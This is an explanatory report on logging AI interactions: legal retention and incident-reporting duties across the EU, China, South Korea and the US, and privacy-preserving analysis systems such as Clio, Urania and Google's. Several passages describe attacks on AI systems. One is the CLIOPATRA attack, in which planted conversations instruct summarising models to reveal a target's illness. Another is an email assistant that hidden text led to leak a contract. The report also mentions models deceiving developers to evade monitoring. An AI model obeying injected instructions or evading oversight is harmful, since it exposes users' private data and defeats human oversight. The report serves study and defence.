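Pseudonymous identifiers such as U-208 let an investigator follow one user's interactions without learning who the user is, as long as a separate department holds the directory of names. The identifier should be random rather than a hash of the user's email address, because anyone with a staff list could match the hash to its owner. Changing the identifiers every month makes it harder to build up a picture of someone's life, but also harder to follow an attack that spans the change.

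The content may still identify people. Readers could work out who wrote an email signed by the only Portuguese-speaking nurse in a small clinic, even without a name. Software can remove such details, but it can also remove too much, as the dispute over "unusable" logs shows. If it blacked out every name, address and organisation in the email case, an investigator might not be able to tell that the contract had gone to a stranger.

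Encryption can keep the people who store a log from reading it if someone else holds the key. In the new designs from Anthropic and OpenAI, the customer can hold it. For an investigation of the customer, it would be better to split the key between the customer and an outside trustee, so that neither could read the log alone. The trustee would also need a backup of the customer's part, since destroying a key has the same effect as deleting the log.

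Some people will still have to read content, and recording their access discourages snooping. By default, no Anthropic employee can read conversations that the company retains under the 30-day rule. A small group of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled route, for example after something is flagged, and they can't suppress or change the record of each access. Eligible customers can get audit logs of this access. The record is most useful if it includes the reason for each access and someone outside the review team checks it. A reviewer who opened 400 conversations for a case that involved 12 would then have to explain why.

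With on-site inspection, outsiders examine the data where it is held and leave without a copy. OpenAI proposed this in September 2024 for its training data, which the publishers wanted to search. They would use OpenAI's laptops in one room in San Francisco, which the court called a "very, very tightly controlled environment". The news plaintiffs complain that this required many trips across the country and that OpenAI made the work harder than they had expected.

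Two months later the parties were arguing over the newspaper's accusation that OpenAI had destroyed data. OpenAI says the newspaper had asked for a change to one of the machines, and the change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive where the newspaper had stored its searches. It says no data was lost and the newspaper only had to run the searches again. Inspectors of usage logs could avoid such disputes by keeping their search programs and results on their own encrypted drive, which would stay in the room but which the company couldn't open or change.

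## What laws require to be logged and retained

Few laws require a company to record what an AI system did in each interaction. Many more require documents about how the system works, or a report after it has caused harm, and a company can often produce either without having kept any conversations. The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general logging requirement, but it covers only high-risk systems and doesn't begin until December 2027.

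### What the AI Act requires a system to log

A system is generally high-risk if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring or border control. An AI safety component in a regulated product, such as a lift or a toy, is also high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment before sale.

Article 12 of the AI Act requires every high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these records must help people notice that the system may have become a risk or has changed substantially, help the provider monitor it after sale, and help the deployer monitor it in use.

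Article 12 of the EU AI Act sets minimum fields for only one use, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a list of wanted people. The log must contain the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. If the camera scans 50,000 faces in a day and the system matches ten, the log needs to include only those ten images. This protects the privacy of the other 49,990 people. An auditor can still check how many matches were wrong, but not how many wanted people the system missed. The required fields also leave out the system's version and the strength of each match.

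For every other high-risk system, the provider has to work out which events serve the three purposes. Times, versions and error codes alone would probably not let anyone notice that a hiring tool ranks women lower, but its provider might still argue that logging them is enough. The European standards now in draft should narrow this freedom somewhat. The Act also requires instructions that explain, where relevant, how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs.

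### Six months for logs, ten years for documents

Articles 19 and 26(6) require the provider and the deployer to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Other laws can change this minimum, and the Act mentions data protection law in particular.

Six months can be too short when incidents surface slowly, as the example in the previous section showed. In such cases, the wording about purpose arguably requires a provider to keep logs longer.

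Each company has to keep only the logs under its control. The customer may have the only log if the provider's software runs on the customer's servers, or no log if the provider hosts the system. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

Article 18 separately requires the provider to keep documents for ten years after the system goes on the market, including the technical documentation, the quality management documentation, and the provider's declaration that the system complies with the Act. An investigator could therefore learn in 2036 what a hiring tool launched in 2028 was supposed to do, but the provider could long since have deleted the record of how the tool treated any particular applicant.

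The time limit for enforcement is also much longer than the minimum retention period for logs. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose AI, can impose fines for up to five years after an infringement. It could open a case four years after the event and find that the company had lawfully deleted the logs after six months.

### Who can demand the logs

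Article 21 of the Act lets a national authority access the logs under a provider's control if it gives its reasons. The Act has no equivalent provision for deployers, who often hold the more useful log. But deployers must cooperate with the authorities, which can also demand data under their general powers in EU product law, so a deployer would probably have to hand over its logs too.

Equality bodies and other public authorities that protect fundamental rights can request "any information or documentation" that companies maintain under the Act, which seems to include logs. Since July 2026 they have made these requests through the national market surveillance authority, which can obtain the material from the provider or the deployer.

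A rejected job applicant has no right to the log under these articles. The Act gives the applicant a right to an explanation from the deployer, and data protection law gives them a right to a copy of their own data. Neither would show how the tool treated other applicants, which is often needed to prove discrimination.

The AI Office has stronger powers over some systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the office alone supervises systems made by the same company or corporate group as the general-purpose model they are built on, with some exceptions. It can inspect these companies' premises and copy their records. It can also order them to retain all the data it considers necessary, and fine them if they don't. Such an order is the closest thing in the Act to a legal hold, but it can't recover data a company has already deleted, and it doesn't bind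 an unrelated employer that only uses the system.

### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights
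- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to report the incident as soon as it has established that the system probably caused it, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement (one that affects people in several member states). A provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

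The deadlines run from the day the company becomes aware of the incident, so a company that rarely checks its logs effectively gets more time than one that checks them daily.

The Act gave the Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance on these reports. A draft came out that September, and no final version seems to have followed. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts indirect harm, such as when a hiring tool rejects well-qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity and the employer then considers only those who passed. However, the draft would limit reports about fundamental rights to significant, large-scale infringements. One unfairly rejected applicant would probably not be enough, and a log of many decisions is needed to tell whether there were others.

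After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it. The provider must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft guidance lists changing log files and disabling monitoring tools as possible examples, but doesn't mention the scheduled deletion of logs. A cautious provider would suspend deletion as soon as it learned of the incident, since investigators can't use deleted logs.

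### The postponement of July 2026

The EU had planned to start most of the high-risk duties on 2 August 2026, but postponed them days earlier because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moves the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

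The regulation didn't change the wording of Articles 12, 18, 19, 21, 26 or 73, but some of its other provisions affect who has to keep logs. A high-risk system that is already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers all copies of the same type and model, including those sold later. A company that sold one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same tool without meeting the logging rules. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Few AI products go years without a significant change, so the exemption may matter less than it seems, but it gives companies a reason to describe their updates as minor.

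The Commission also has to specify, by 2 August 2027, where existing product rules protect people at least as well as the AI Act does. It can then limit the Act's requirements for those products, including those in Articles 12, 19 and 21. AI in machinery has moved out of the Act's main regime. The Commission has to add matching requirements, including those on keeping logs, to the machinery rules, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

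The first mandatory incident reports are unlikely before December 2027. The start date in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* is 2 August 2026, and the regulation did not postpone that article. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the regulation did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

### General-purpose models and chatbots

General-purpose models have their own chapter in the Act. Its obligations have applied since 2 August 2025, and the law firm Cooley notes that the postponement didn't affect them.

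The incident duty in this chapter covers only models with systemic risk. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Under Article 55, the provider must "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has published a template for these reports and doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. The draft guidance on high-risk systems doesn't cover this duty, but the law firm Latham & Watkins advises companies subject to both sets of rules to align their procedures.

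The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives the details. Signing it is voluntary, and companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death, and 15 for most other serious harm. They must describe the chain of events, the model outputs that contributed, and the inputs that led to those outputs. They must keep this documentation for at least five years.

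None of this requires a provider to log ordinary conversations, because the duty to document begins with an incident. If the provider deleted the inputs before it learned of the harm, it will have to rely on the user's copy.

A general chatbot usually doesn't have to log each interaction either, because the high-risk rules depend on what the provider intends the system for. A chatbot with millions of users doesn't become a hiring system just because some of them ask it which of two applicants to hire. But a company that adapts the chatbot for hiring takes on the duties of a provider of a high-risk system.

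Leaving chatbots out of Article 12 protects their users' privacy, but it also exempts systems that reach a very large number of people. The flattering version of GPT-4o probably had far more users than any hiring tool, and Article 12 would not have required OpenAI to log any of their conversations.

### China and South Korea

China's minimum is much broader. Since June 2017, its Cybersecurity Law has required network operators, which include almost any company that runs an online service, to keep network logs for at least six months. These logs cover security events and how the network operates. They might show that a user connected to a chatbot at 09:14, but not necessarily what the user asked.

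China's labelling rules for AI-generated content, in force since 1 September 2025, also require providers to keep a log in one case. Providers normally have to label such content visibly, but a user can ask for an unlabelled copy if the user agreement makes clear that the user is then responsible for labelling it. The provider must log who received the copy and keep that log, again for at least six months. An investigator could use it to trace the source of a fake video.

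China's 2023 measures on generative AI forbid providers from unlawfully retaining inputs and usage records that could identify a user. A six-month log duty therefore doesn't require providers to store every conversation.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and mainly requires documents. Companies must manage the risks of "high-impact" AI, which includes systems that evaluate job applicants, arrange human oversight of it, and document what they have done. The implementing decree requires them to keep these documents for five years. Developers of the largest models must also set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. This is hard to do without some kind of log, but the law lets companies decide what the logs contain.

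### US state laws

California's employment rules come closest to requiring the content of a usage log. Since 1 October 2025, employers have had to keep "automated-decision system data" for four years, compared with the AI Act's minimum of six months. The term covers the system's inputs and outputs, such as an applicant's answers and the resulting score, as well as data used to customise the system for the employer. But the duty applies to records that the employer creates or receives. It doesn't require the software to generate a log, so a tool that discards its scores immediately could leave the employer with little to keep.

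California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of the most capable models. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. If they redact a published document, they must keep the unredacted information for five years. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

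SB 53 does not require usage logs, but one type of incident that developers must report would be very difficult to detect without them. This incident occurs when a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The investigation of OpenAI's agents showed that finding such behaviour can involve comparing a model's reasoning with its tool calls across many transcripts.

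New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but has a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. It also requires documents and reports rather than a log of each interaction.

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, then postponed it and replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The replacement, SB 26-189, covers automated decisions in areas such as employment and lending and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers and deployers must keep compliance records for at least three years. This is mainly a documentation duty, although a company might need some records of individual decisions to show that it notified the people affected.

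At the federal level, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. The commitments Reuters reported in December cover internal safety teams, outside auditors and minimum standards for internal controls, but not usage logs. Those standards are due by 31 January 2027 and could still include logging.

### Financial record-keeping

US financial firms had to keep records long before they used AI. Under Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 17a-4, brokers must keep the business communications they send and receive, and any approvals of them, for at least three years. Investment advisers must generally keep their records for five. Brokers must store electronic records either in a form that nobody can overwrite or in a system whose audit trail can recreate the original after a change. This storage requirement is stricter than the AI Act, whose logging articles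 don't require tamper-evident storage.

By August 2026, neither the SEC nor FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, had written a retention rule specifically for AI, according to PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026). In the article, a panel of securities lawyers, compliance executives and technology suppliers said that existing recordkeeping duties generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work. The technology firm Red Oak assembled the panel, and suppliers of compliance software have a commercial reason to read the rules broadly.

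If an AI assistant drafts an email to a client and the broker sends it, the firm has to keep the email. It is less clear whether the firm also has to keep the prompt and any rejected drafts. FINRA's 2026 oversight report suggests keeping logs of prompts and outputs and tracking the model version, but as good practice, not a new rule.

US regulators have imposed more than $2 billion in penalties on financial firms whose staff sent business messages through WhatsApp and other channels the firms didn't archive. Regulators might raise similar concerns about a firm that let its brokers discuss clients' trades with an unlogged chatbot.

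### The rules compared

| Rule | Who | What they keep or report | How long | Who can demand or receive it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Logs of events | At least 6 months | National authorities; the AI Office for some systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products |
| EU AI Act, Article 18 | Providers of high-risk systems | Documents | 10 years after the system goes on the market | National authorities | Same dates |
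| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Incident reports | No period for logs | National authorities or the AI Office | 2 August 2026 on paper, probably December 2027 in practice |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and Code of Practice | Providers of models with systemic risk | Incident documentation and reports | At least 5 years under the Code | The AI Office | 2 August 2025 |
| China, Cybersecurity Law | Network operators | Network logs | At least 6 months | Police and internet regulators | 1 June 2017 |
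| China, labelling rules | Providers that supply unlabelled AI content | Logs of recipients | At least 6 months | Internet regulators | 1 September 2025 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Companies that offer high-impact AI | Documents | 5 years | Ministry of Science and ICT | 22 January 2026 |
| California, employment rules | Employers | Data from automated decisions | 4 years | Civil Rights Department | 1 October 2025 |
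| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most capable models | Documents and incident reports | 5 years for redacted information | Office of Emergency Services, for incident reports | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of the most capable models | Documents and incident reports | No period for logs | State regulators | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers of automated decision systems | Compliance records | At least 3 years | Attorney general | 1 January 2027 |
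| US, SEC Rule 17a-4 | Brokers | Business communications and their approvals | At least 3 years | SEC and FINRA | Long before AI |

The retention periods in the table are not directly comparable. An investigator could learn more about a particular failure from six months of event logs than from ten years of technical documentation.

### The email assistant

The employer in the email case is in Ireland, so the AI Act applies. But summarising mail is not a use listed in Annex III, and the assistant isn't a safety component, so the Act wouldn't require the employer to keep a log of the leak, even after December 2027. If the contract contained personal data, the employer might have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours, but it would have to describe the breach from whatever records it had.

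The model provider probably wouldn't have to report the leak either, because losing one confidential contract is unlikely to count as a serious incident. If the same hidden text worked against hundreds of companies and exposed their customers' personal data, a provider of a model with systemic risk might have to report it.

If the employer were a US broker instead, it would probably have archived the outgoing email with the contract attached, and the stranger's message too, since many firms archive all their mail. An investigator would then have the hidden instruction in its original formatting for at least three years, under a rule unrelated to AI. The archive would still lack the model's reasoning trace and the failed filter checks.

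The employer could also bring the assistant under the AI Act by changing its purpose. If the employer had it rank the job applications that arrive by email, the employer would become the provider of a high-risk system. The original supplier would then have to help by providing information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses in advance.

### A hiring system

Suppose a software company launches a hiring tool in January 2028, built on another company's language model. According to *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, such a tool usually extracts facts from each CV, converts them into numbers, scores the applicant against the job description and draws up a shortlist, from which a person chooses.

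The software company is the provider and the employers are deployers, so both have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. A useful log would include the extracted facts, the score, the shortlist cut-off, the versions of the tool and the model, and the recruiter's decision. A tool might misread a two-column CV and leave out five years of someone's experience. An investigator could find that mistake by comparing the extracted facts with the original CV, but not from the score alone, which would only suggest a weak candidate.

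The model's developer isn't the provider of the hiring tool, so Article 19 doesn't require it to keep its own record of the calls. But the Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the tool's provider needs to comply. This agreement is the obvious place to settle who keeps the prompts and for how long, particularly if the tool's provider has chosen zero data retention.

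Keeping logs for six months may be too short to protect rejected job applicants. If an Irish employer uses an AI tool and turns down an applicant on 10 January 2028, the employer and the tool's provider could delete the log on 10 July. Ireland generally allows six months for a discrimination complaint, and up to twelve if there is a good reason for the delay, so the evidence could be gone before the employer hears of the complaint. A Californian employer that used the same tool on the same day would have to keep the applicant's data until at least January 2032. The Irish employer can't simply copy the Californian period, because it would have to justify keeping personal data for that long under the GDPR.

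Checking for ethnic bias also requires data on people's ethnicity, which the log normally shouldn't contain. The AI Act lets providers process such sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and since July 2026 it has let deployers do so too. They have to use pseudonyms or similar safeguards, keep the data from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the data's retention period ends. The software company could use this exception to test whether its tool ranks people of one ethnicity lower. But the ban on sharing means it probably couldn't give the underlying data to researchers who wanted to compare hiring tools from several companies.

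## Summarising conversations without revealing them

A company that can't share its users' conversations may still be able to describe them. In December 2024, Anthropic published a method in which language models read conversations in bulk and report only what large groups of them have in common. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system and its testing. Other researchers have since copied it, attacked it and tried to build a version with a mathematical guarantee of privacy.

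### How Clio works

Clio takes a sample of conversations and records facets of each one. A facet is a single attribute of a conversation, such as the task the user wants done. Ordinary software computes simple facets, such as the number of turns. For the others, a small Claude model answers a question about the conversation in one sentence, under instructions to leave out private details.

A second model converts each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that places sentences with similar meanings close together. The k-means algorithm then sorts the sentences into clusters. It picks a set of centres, assigns each sentence to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its sentences, and repeats until the clusters stop changing. A large run can have thousands of clusters.

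Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. A larger Claude model reads a sample of sentences from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private details. Another model then scores each description for privacy from 1 (could identify one person) to 5 (no identifying details), and Clio removes those that fail. It arranges the rest in a hierarchy that analysts can browse as a map.

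Processing 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81, so expense is hardly an obstacle.

The clusters depend heavily on the question asked about each conversation. If the question is what the user asked for, the email assistant's leak is grouped with thousands of harmless interactions about summarising mail. Asking whether the assistant did anything the user hadn't requested might separate the leak from them.

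### How well it did in tests

For the main accuracy test, Claude wrote 19,476 invented conversations in 15 languages, spread over 20 known topics. Clio clustered them without seeing the topics, then matched each cluster to one of the 20. It put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. On a similar set of conversations about harmful subjects, accuracy was 84%.

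These conditions made the task fairly easy. An analyst with real data has no list of correct topics to match against, and conversations that a model writes to fit a topic are probably tidier than real ones. Staff therefore also checked 200 real conversations, half of which a safety filter had flagged, and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left some topics out but usually kept the more harmful requests.

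To test privacy, Tamkin and colleagues had a model score 5,000 real conversations at successive stages. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with about 1.5% of the one-sentence summaries. None of the cluster descriptions scored 3 or below. To check the scoring model, the team gave it 1,237 descriptions, 630 of which contained fictional private details that people and models had inserted. It classified 98% of the descriptions correctly.

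The result for cluster descriptions is based on few cases. At the 100 conversations per cluster that the team assumes in its cost estimate, 5,000 conversations yield only about 50 descriptions. By the rule of three, finding no leaks in 50 descriptions is compatible with a true leak rate of up to 6%. The test also relied on the same kind of model that Clio uses as its last safeguard, so both may miss the same details.

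Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio has no formal privacy guarantee. They found such guarantees difficult to apply to free text, so they rely on several imperfect layers of protection, which they say could fail together.

### From safety monitoring to outside research

Anthropic's safety staff use a version that skips the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and lets a small number of authorised people trace results back to accounts. One run exposed a network of automated accounts producing text to manipulate search engines. No individual conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the coordination was obvious when they were grouped together.

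Comparing clusters with the flags from Anthropic's safety filters also revealed mistakes in the filters. They had flagged combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters and requests for help with CVs, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

In 2026, Anthropic opened the system, now called Anthropic Insights, to outside teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes the pilot. Each team wrote its own questions and received results from about 250,000 conversations without seeing the conversations. The Stanford team found that over half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo.

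Anthropic's staff read every cluster description before handing over the results. They redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026). The contracts let Anthropic review the work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but did not let it block inconvenient findings.

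The pilot also showed how easily a badly worded question can produce misleading results. The teams tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could compare the answers with the text. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's data, and some questions that worked on WildChat failed on Claude's data. Anthropic withheld all the results for one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading clusters.

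Questions about harm are particularly risky because if a question asks what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in every one. The instructions for writing descriptions also favour naming harms clearly, so ordinary legal guidance may be described as "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Anthropic therefore advises against using cluster sizes to measure how common a harm is, and recommends using fixed categories to measure it and clusters to illustrate it. An auditor who wants to know how often an email assistant leaks information should likewise count leaks with a fixed category.

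### Planted secrets and planted conversations

A cluster description can leak private details by quoting someone. To measure this in *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) generated 3,000 synthetic conversations and planted "canaries", unique invented strings such as email addresses and phone numbers, in about 60% of them. Mehta then clustered the conversations and searched the published summaries for the exact canary strings.

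When the summaries quoted example conversations, canaries leaked from 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Mehta then withheld clusters of fewer than 25 conversations, which left 32 of the original 54, and ran a program that blanked out text in the format of an email address, phone number, postcode or canary. No canaries leaked from the remaining clusters.

The first result is a good reason never to quote users in a summary. The second is less impressive than it looks, because the program's search patterns included the canaries' own format. The program would have missed a description in ordinary words that fits only one person. Mehta tested the two defences only together, so their separate effects are unknown. The benchmark didn't include summaries written by a language model, so the 96% leak rate doesn't apply to Clio.

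*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes a more direct attack, tested on a local copy of Clio. The attacker knows a few facts about a target and plants conversations that resemble the target's and contain instructions to the models that write the summaries. If the planted conversations end up in the same cluster as the target's, the published description may reveal the target's secret. A minimum cluster size gives little protection when the attacker planted most of the conversations in the cluster.

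The targets were 100 invented medical conversations, each mixed into 1,000 real ones from WildChat. The attacker knew the person's age, sex and one symptom, and wanted to learn the illness. With Claude models running Clio, the attacker named the right illness for 39% of the targets, compared with 22% when guessing from the known facts alone. A more cautious version of the attack answered for only 17% of the targets but was right every time. With Alibaba's Qwen models, the cautious version answered for 65% and was right for nearly all of them.

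In a further experiment, the attack extracted illnesses from 163 cluster descriptions, and Clio's privacy-checking model flagged none of them. It gave more than half of them the top score, on the grounds that they contained no names and that age and sex are common facts. But common facts can identify a person when combined.

Larger samples made the attack harder. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, it succeeded against only 2% of the targets with Claude models, even though the attacker knew five symptoms.

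Anthropic considers planting conversations possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. It publishes the dates of a study's sample only afterwards, and the planted conversations would have to be picked in random sampling and pass both automated and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance, and that some malicious users already send conversations to Claude in bulk.

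Anthropic's argument seems stronger for occasional studies. If a study samples 250,000 out of, say, 100 million conversations, any particular conversation has a 1 in 400 chance of being included, so an attack on one conversation will nearly always fail. But a system that continuously summarised all conversations wouldn't have this protection.

Anthropic also commissioned a privacy audit from a team at Imperial College London, which had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits. The team couldn't identify any users from the pilot's results, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the description repeated distinctive phrases from the software, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially. The audit is reassuring about those results, but it didn't test what happens when someone plants conversations beforehand.

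### Differential privacy

Differential privacy replaces judgements about which details are sensitive with a limit on how much any one record can affect what is published. Suppose x and x′ are two sets of conversations that are identical except that one of them has an extra conversation. M is a method that produces results with some randomness, and E is any set of possible results. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every E:

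Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one conversation can change the probability of any result. At ε = 0.1, the conversation can make a result at most 1.1 times as likely. The factor is 2.7 at ε = 1, 148 at ε = 5, and about 22,000 at ε = 10. Delta (δ), often around one in 100,000, is a small allowance for cases that exceed this limit.

For example, suppose an insurer thinks there is a 10% chance that the data include a certain conversation about an illness. Leaving δ aside, results published at ε = 1 can raise that estimate to at most 23%. At ε = 10, the limit is above 99.9%, which is almost no protection.

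Differentially private methods usually add random noise to counts. The privacy guarantee holds regardless of what a reader already knows, and nothing anyone does with the published results can weaken it. But each further release from the same data weakens the overall guarantee, because the epsilons, which limit the privacy loss from each release, add up.

### Urania's private summaries

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, applied differential privacy to a system like Clio. They did so because, according to Google Research's *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, protections that depend on a model following its instructions may not hold up as the models change.

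Urania also summarises and embeds each conversation, but its clustering algorithm adds noise and releases only the cluster centres. Urania then assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, adds noise to the size of each cluster, and skips clusters whose noisy size is too small.

In Urania, the model that describes each cluster of conversations receives only keywords, never the conversations themselves. Another model first picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania then counts the keywords in each cluster, adds noise to the counts, and passes the most frequent keywords to the describing model. The list comes either from public data or from words that many private conversations share, so a word that only one person used is very unlikely to get in.

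Urania's privacy protections severely reduce its coverage. Liu and colleagues ran Urania and a simplified copy of Clio on the same public conversations and measured what share of the copy's topics Urania also found. Each epsilon total below is the sum of the noise settings for every step.

| Setting | Total epsilon | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72% |
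| Low privacy | 14 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 5 | 8% |

Even the "high privacy" setting allows a factor of 148, and it covers only 8% of the topics. The main cause of the low coverage is the clustering step, which produced about 3,700 clusters at the loosest setting and 300 at the strictest.

A language model that compared the summaries preferred Urania's 62% to 70% of the time. This doesn't show that Urania's summaries were good, since both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when the model rated them separately. In one example, a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian. The ordinary summary was about Russian language support, while Urania's was "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", possibly because "Russian" was not on the keyword list.

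To measure the gain in privacy, Liu and colleagues tried to detect from the summaries whether a set of about 100 conversations had included one sensitive conversation. They scored detection by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detector scored 0.53 on Urania's summaries and 0.58 on those from the copy of Clio. The difference could easily be chance, because each score comes from 200 runs, half of them including the sensitive conversation, and has a standard error of about 0.04.

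The attack by Annamalai and colleagues is a better test. Against Clio, the cautious version of the attack was always right when it named an illness. Against Urania at ε = 25, it was right between 15% and 51% of the time, depending on the models, because the noise could put an unrelated illness into the description. At ε = 50, the range was 58% to 100%. So noise helps even when ε is too high to guarantee much privacy.

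Urania's guarantee also covers one conversation at a time. Someone who discusses an illness in 20 conversations gets a much weaker guarantee, with an epsilon up to 20 times as large.

### Analysis that the operator can't watch

Urania protects users from readers of the published summaries, but the company that runs it still holds the raw conversations. Google has built a system that also keeps the operator from seeing the conversations, by running the analysis inside trusted execution environments. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes the design.

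A user's phone encrypts the data and attaches a policy that names the programs allowed to process them. A key service running in a trusted execution environment releases the decryption key only to those programs. A language model, also running in a trusted execution environment, sorts each item into a category. Another program counts the items in each category, adds noise to the counts, and releases them.

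Google uses this for Recorder, an app on its Pixel phones that transcribes speech. If users have agreed to help improve the app, their phones upload some transcripts, and a small Gemma model sorts them by topic so the developers can learn how many are notes to self and how many are business meetings. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, report an epsilon of 1 for these totals, far stricter than any of Urania's settings. They describe this as protection for each user, whereas Cheu and colleagues write that the system protects each upload. These guarantees are equivalent only if each phone uploads once in the period covered.

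The code is open, so anyone can rebuild the programs from it and compare them with the entries in a public log. Before uploading, the phone checks that the log includes the key service and the policy. The policy fixes epsilon, delta and how many times an upload can count towards a result.

However, outsiders can't confirm that Google deletes uploads on time. The system doesn't yet prevent leaks through side channels, such as the length of encrypted data or the timing of a program. Users also have to trust that the chip's manufacturer isn't colluding with Google. A later design, in Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, adds cryptography so that privacy depends less on any single party.

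The policy doesn't specify which question the language model answers, because the noise protects users whatever the question. This is convenient for developers, but it means the checks cover privacy and not accuracy. If the model files business meetings under reminders, the totals will be wrong and every check will still pass.

| Approach | Guarantee | Detail | What users have to trust | Rare harms |
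|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clio, published results | None, only tests and audits | Thousands of described clusters | Anthropic and its models' judgement | Hidden if the cluster is too small |
| Clio, safety runs | None, and results lead back to accounts | The most | Anthropic's access controls | Visible if the summary mentions them |
| Urania | Differential privacy for each conversation | Broad topics | The company holding the conversations | Hidden |
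| Google's system | Differential privacy for each upload, in programs outsiders can check | Totals by category | The hardware and the published code | A noisy total, if someone chose the category in advance |

Google's approach is the best of these for publishing regular statistics, but it is poor at finding problems nobody has thought of, which Clio does well. Urania is meant to do both, but its summaries are still too vague for most oversight.

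### Why protecting individuals hides rare events

Differential privacy requires that the results hardly change when one conversation is added or removed, but an investigator wants them to change noticeably, at least when that conversation contains a serious incident.

The definition quantifies this conflict. Suppose a monitoring system raises an alarm in 1% of runs when there has been no incident. At ε = 1, an incident in a single conversation can raise the chance of an alarm to at most about 2.7%. A better monitor could not exceed this limit, because a monitor that reliably detected one conversation would, by definition, not be private.

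Thresholds have a similar effect. Suppose software gives each interaction one short, free-form label and publishes only the labels that pass the noisy threshold Urania uses to build keyword lists. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, Urania's formula gives a threshold of 11.

| Interactions with the label | Chance that the label appears |
|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 1 in 100,000 |
| 5 | About 1 in 1,500 |
| 10 | 10% |
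| 12 | 73% |
| 15 | 99% |

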